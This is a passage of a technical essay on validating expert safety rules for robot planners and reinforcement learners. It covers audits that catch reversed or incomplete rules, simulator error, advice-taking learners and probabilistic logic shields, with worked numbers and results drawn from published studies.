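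In such a case, the audit's findings depend on the trace. Suppose the reversed template is "drive fast if and only if the probability of heavy obstruction is at least x", and the trace has 70 fast moves at a probability of 0.01 and 30 slow moves at 0.40. Setting x to 0 makes the rule always require full speed, which flags the 30 slow moves. Setting x above 0.40 flags the 70 fast moves. The solver sets x to 0 because that breaks fewer clauses, so the audit reports that the robot was wrong to slow down among obstacles. If the expert also requires x ≥ 0.9, the audit instead flags the fast moves on a clear path, as in Mazzi's example.

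Someone who reads either list would see the mistake. The number of violations alone would not reveal it, because a badly configured planner can also break a correct rule many times. If the expert writes the reversed rule with a one-way arrow and no hard requirement, the list is empty, because x = 0 fits every trace. A shield built from the reversed rule with x ≥ 0.9 would forbid full speed on a clear path and allow it in heavy clutter. So it makes sense to audit a planner with a rule, and look at the worst violations, before using the rule as a shield.

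People can detect a reversed rule from labelled runs without reading the rule. Suppose unsafe runs pass close to a hazard, safe runs stay away from it, and the expert writes "always stay closer than d". Yifru and Baheri's score f, the average of the two error shares, is then at least 0.5 for every d, so the rule does no better than one that accepts every run.

Subtler structural errors are harder to find. The "or" in the robot's risk limit allowed moves at twice the permitted risk, but the audit did not reveal this, probably because the robot rarely or never held the beliefs under which this could happen.

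### A missing variable

A missing variable shows up as a pattern in the violations, like the cluster on one short stretch of path that led Mazzi to revise his template. With a single threshold of 0.88, the robot that sometimes carries a load would violate the rule in two ways, by driving fast below the threshold when it is empty and slowly above it when it is loaded.

A planner that makes random errors also takes different actions at the same belief, as the faulty Tiger planner did at about 0.85. To distinguish random errors from a variable missing from the template, an engineer can check whether another recorded quantity, such as the load, predicts the planner's action. If the load does, the template needs to include it. This check works only if the trace records more than one value of the load.

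A data-only method can have the advantage here. A decision tree that receives the load as an input can split on it even if no one thought of doing so. ILASP can do something similar only if its vocabulary includes the load, as it included "is a temporary file" when Ma and colleagues repaired their deletion rule.

### A wrong model of the world

A trace from a simulator can't show that the simulator is wrong. The risk limit for the speed-control robot uses collision probabilities from the same simulator as the planner. If a fast move on a clear segment actually led to a crash 6% of the time, instead of the simulator's 2.8%, neither the planner nor the solver would detect the error. At the belief that the hard clause tests, the risk would be 6.6%, but the solver would still calculate 3.7% and report that the rule meets the 5% limit.

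An engineer who relied on real crashes would find the error slowly. In 100 fast moves on clear segments, the simulator predicts about 3 crashes and the real robot would have about 6. Even if the simulator were right, about 6% of such sets of 100 moves would have six or more crashes. To detect an error of this size, the engineer needs hundreds of real moves or a direct measurement of the collision rate.

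The hard bounds of the water tank are easier to check, because a single second of inflow faster than they allow proves them wrong. That second also voids the shield's proof. When an engineer applies a constraint learned from safe demonstrations to a machine that moves differently, there is no such warning.

### Experiments with imperfect advice

An older line of research treats the expert's rule as advice that a learner may override. In Maclin and Shavlik's *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, a person watches a reinforcement learner and makes suggestions in a simple programming language. In an example from Kansas State University lecture slides (2000), an agent that is surrounded, with an enemy near, should push east and then move east. A program inserts the advice into the neural network that the agent uses to rate its actions, and further training can change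 the advice like any other part of the network.

Advice raised the agent's rewards whenever it came during training. In the longer account, *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) add that later advice can bring further gains, but their claims about gains are for good advice. The lecture slides describe training after the advice is given as a way to remove the effects of poor advice. In *Advice-based Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues (2006) had the same goal for knowledge carried over from an earlier task, which should speed up learning if it fits the new task and not slow it down if it doesn't.

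*KoGuN* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2020) tested rules that were crude from the start. The rules use fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be partly true. In the rule "if the car is far to the right, steer left", the truth of "far" might be 0 up to a deviation of 2, then rise steadily to 1 at a deviation of 4. A rule applies only as strongly as its least true condition. Each condition and each rule also has trainable weights, so training can strengthen useful rules and switch off useless ones.

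A neural network then produces a corrected set of preferences, and the agent acts on a weighted average of the two. The rules have a weight of 0.7 at the start of training and 0.1 at the end. Suppose the rules give "push right" a preference of 0.8 and "push left" 0.2, and the network has learned the opposite (invented numbers):

| Weight of the rules | Push right | Push left | Probability of pushing right |
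| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1% |

If the network is right, the bad rule controls the agent early in training and has almost no influence by the end. This is acceptable in a simulator, but a real machine could do a lot of damage before the rule's weight falls.

In four simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, agents with the rules needed far fewer updates to learn than agents without them, although the rules alone performed poorly. The advantage grew when the agent received its reward only every 50, 100 or 250 steps. In the pole task, trainable rules also worked better than fixed ones. The six rules for this task were rough but pointed in the right direction. For example, they pushed the cart towards the side where the pole was falling. The experiment therefore tested imprecise advice, not the harder case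 of reversed advice.

The rules that Meli and colleagues learned from a weak planner come closer to that, and they did POMCP little harm until it had to follow them. But a learner that can overrule a bad rule can also overrule a good one, so this kind of advice can't replace a safety limit.

### Shields with noisy sensors and an incomplete rule

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, look for a middle way between a suggestion and a ban. Their shield makes each action more or less likely according to how safe it is:

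new probability of a = old probability of a · P(safe | a) / P(safe)

Here P(safe) is the average safety of the policy before the correction. Suppose a car's policy accelerates or brakes with equal probability, and braking is always safe. In an example from the paper, a sensor gives an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time. Accelerating is then safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, and the shield lowers the probability of accelerating from 50% to 0.28 / 1.28, or 22%.

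A hard shield requires a yes-or-no input, so it rounds the sensor's estimate of the probability of an obstacle. At 80%, it blocks acceleration completely. At 40%, it rounds down to "no obstacle" and does nothing, although accelerating would cause a crash 36% of the time. The probabilistic shield would lower the probability of accelerating to 39%. During training, it also adds a penalty for unsafe policies.

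Yang and colleagues tested this in three games. In the first, the agent collects stars near stationary fires, in the second the fires move, and in the third a car has to stay on a track. Both kinds of shield received the same rules and sensors, while a learner with no shield (PPO, a standard algorithm) received neither. These are the reductions in rule violations during training with the probabilistic shield:

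| Compared with | Perfect sensors | Noisy sensors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No shield | 50.2% | 51.3% |
| Hard shield | 25.7% | 24.5% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that rounding noisy readings is harmful. But the advantage over the hard shield is just as large with perfect sensors, where rounding loses nothing, and even the noisy sensors were more than 99% accurate, so most of the advantage must have another cause. One possible cause, which they suggest themselves, is that a learner behind a hard shield updates its policy as if it had made the shield's choices itself, which can lead it to a worse policy.

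In the car game, the sensors report where the grass is but not the car's speed or how much it will slide, so an action can look safe and still take the car off the track. With perfect sensors, the learner with the hard shield left the track 18% more often than the learner with no shield. The probabilistic shield reduced violations by 50.2%, though the paper gives the same figure for all games together, so one of the two may be a misprint. A hard shield that sometimes accepted any action, whatever the sensors reported, reduced violations by 37.8%. Yang and colleagues explain that when the sensors don't capture all of the danger, the learner has to take some risks to discover the rest.

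A rule can also miss danger because it looks only one step ahead. In the game with moving fires, Yang and colleagues gave the shield more sensors so that it could look further:

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Violations (normalised) | Return (normalised) | Evaluation time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
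| 4 | 40 | not reported | not reported | 27.39 |

The second step brought most of the benefit, and the fourth was too slow to be practical.

In these games, the researchers knew what the sensors left out. The expert rules that Ma and colleagues tested in 2026 had unintended gaps, and the repair program could find them only because people had already labelled the unsafe runs.
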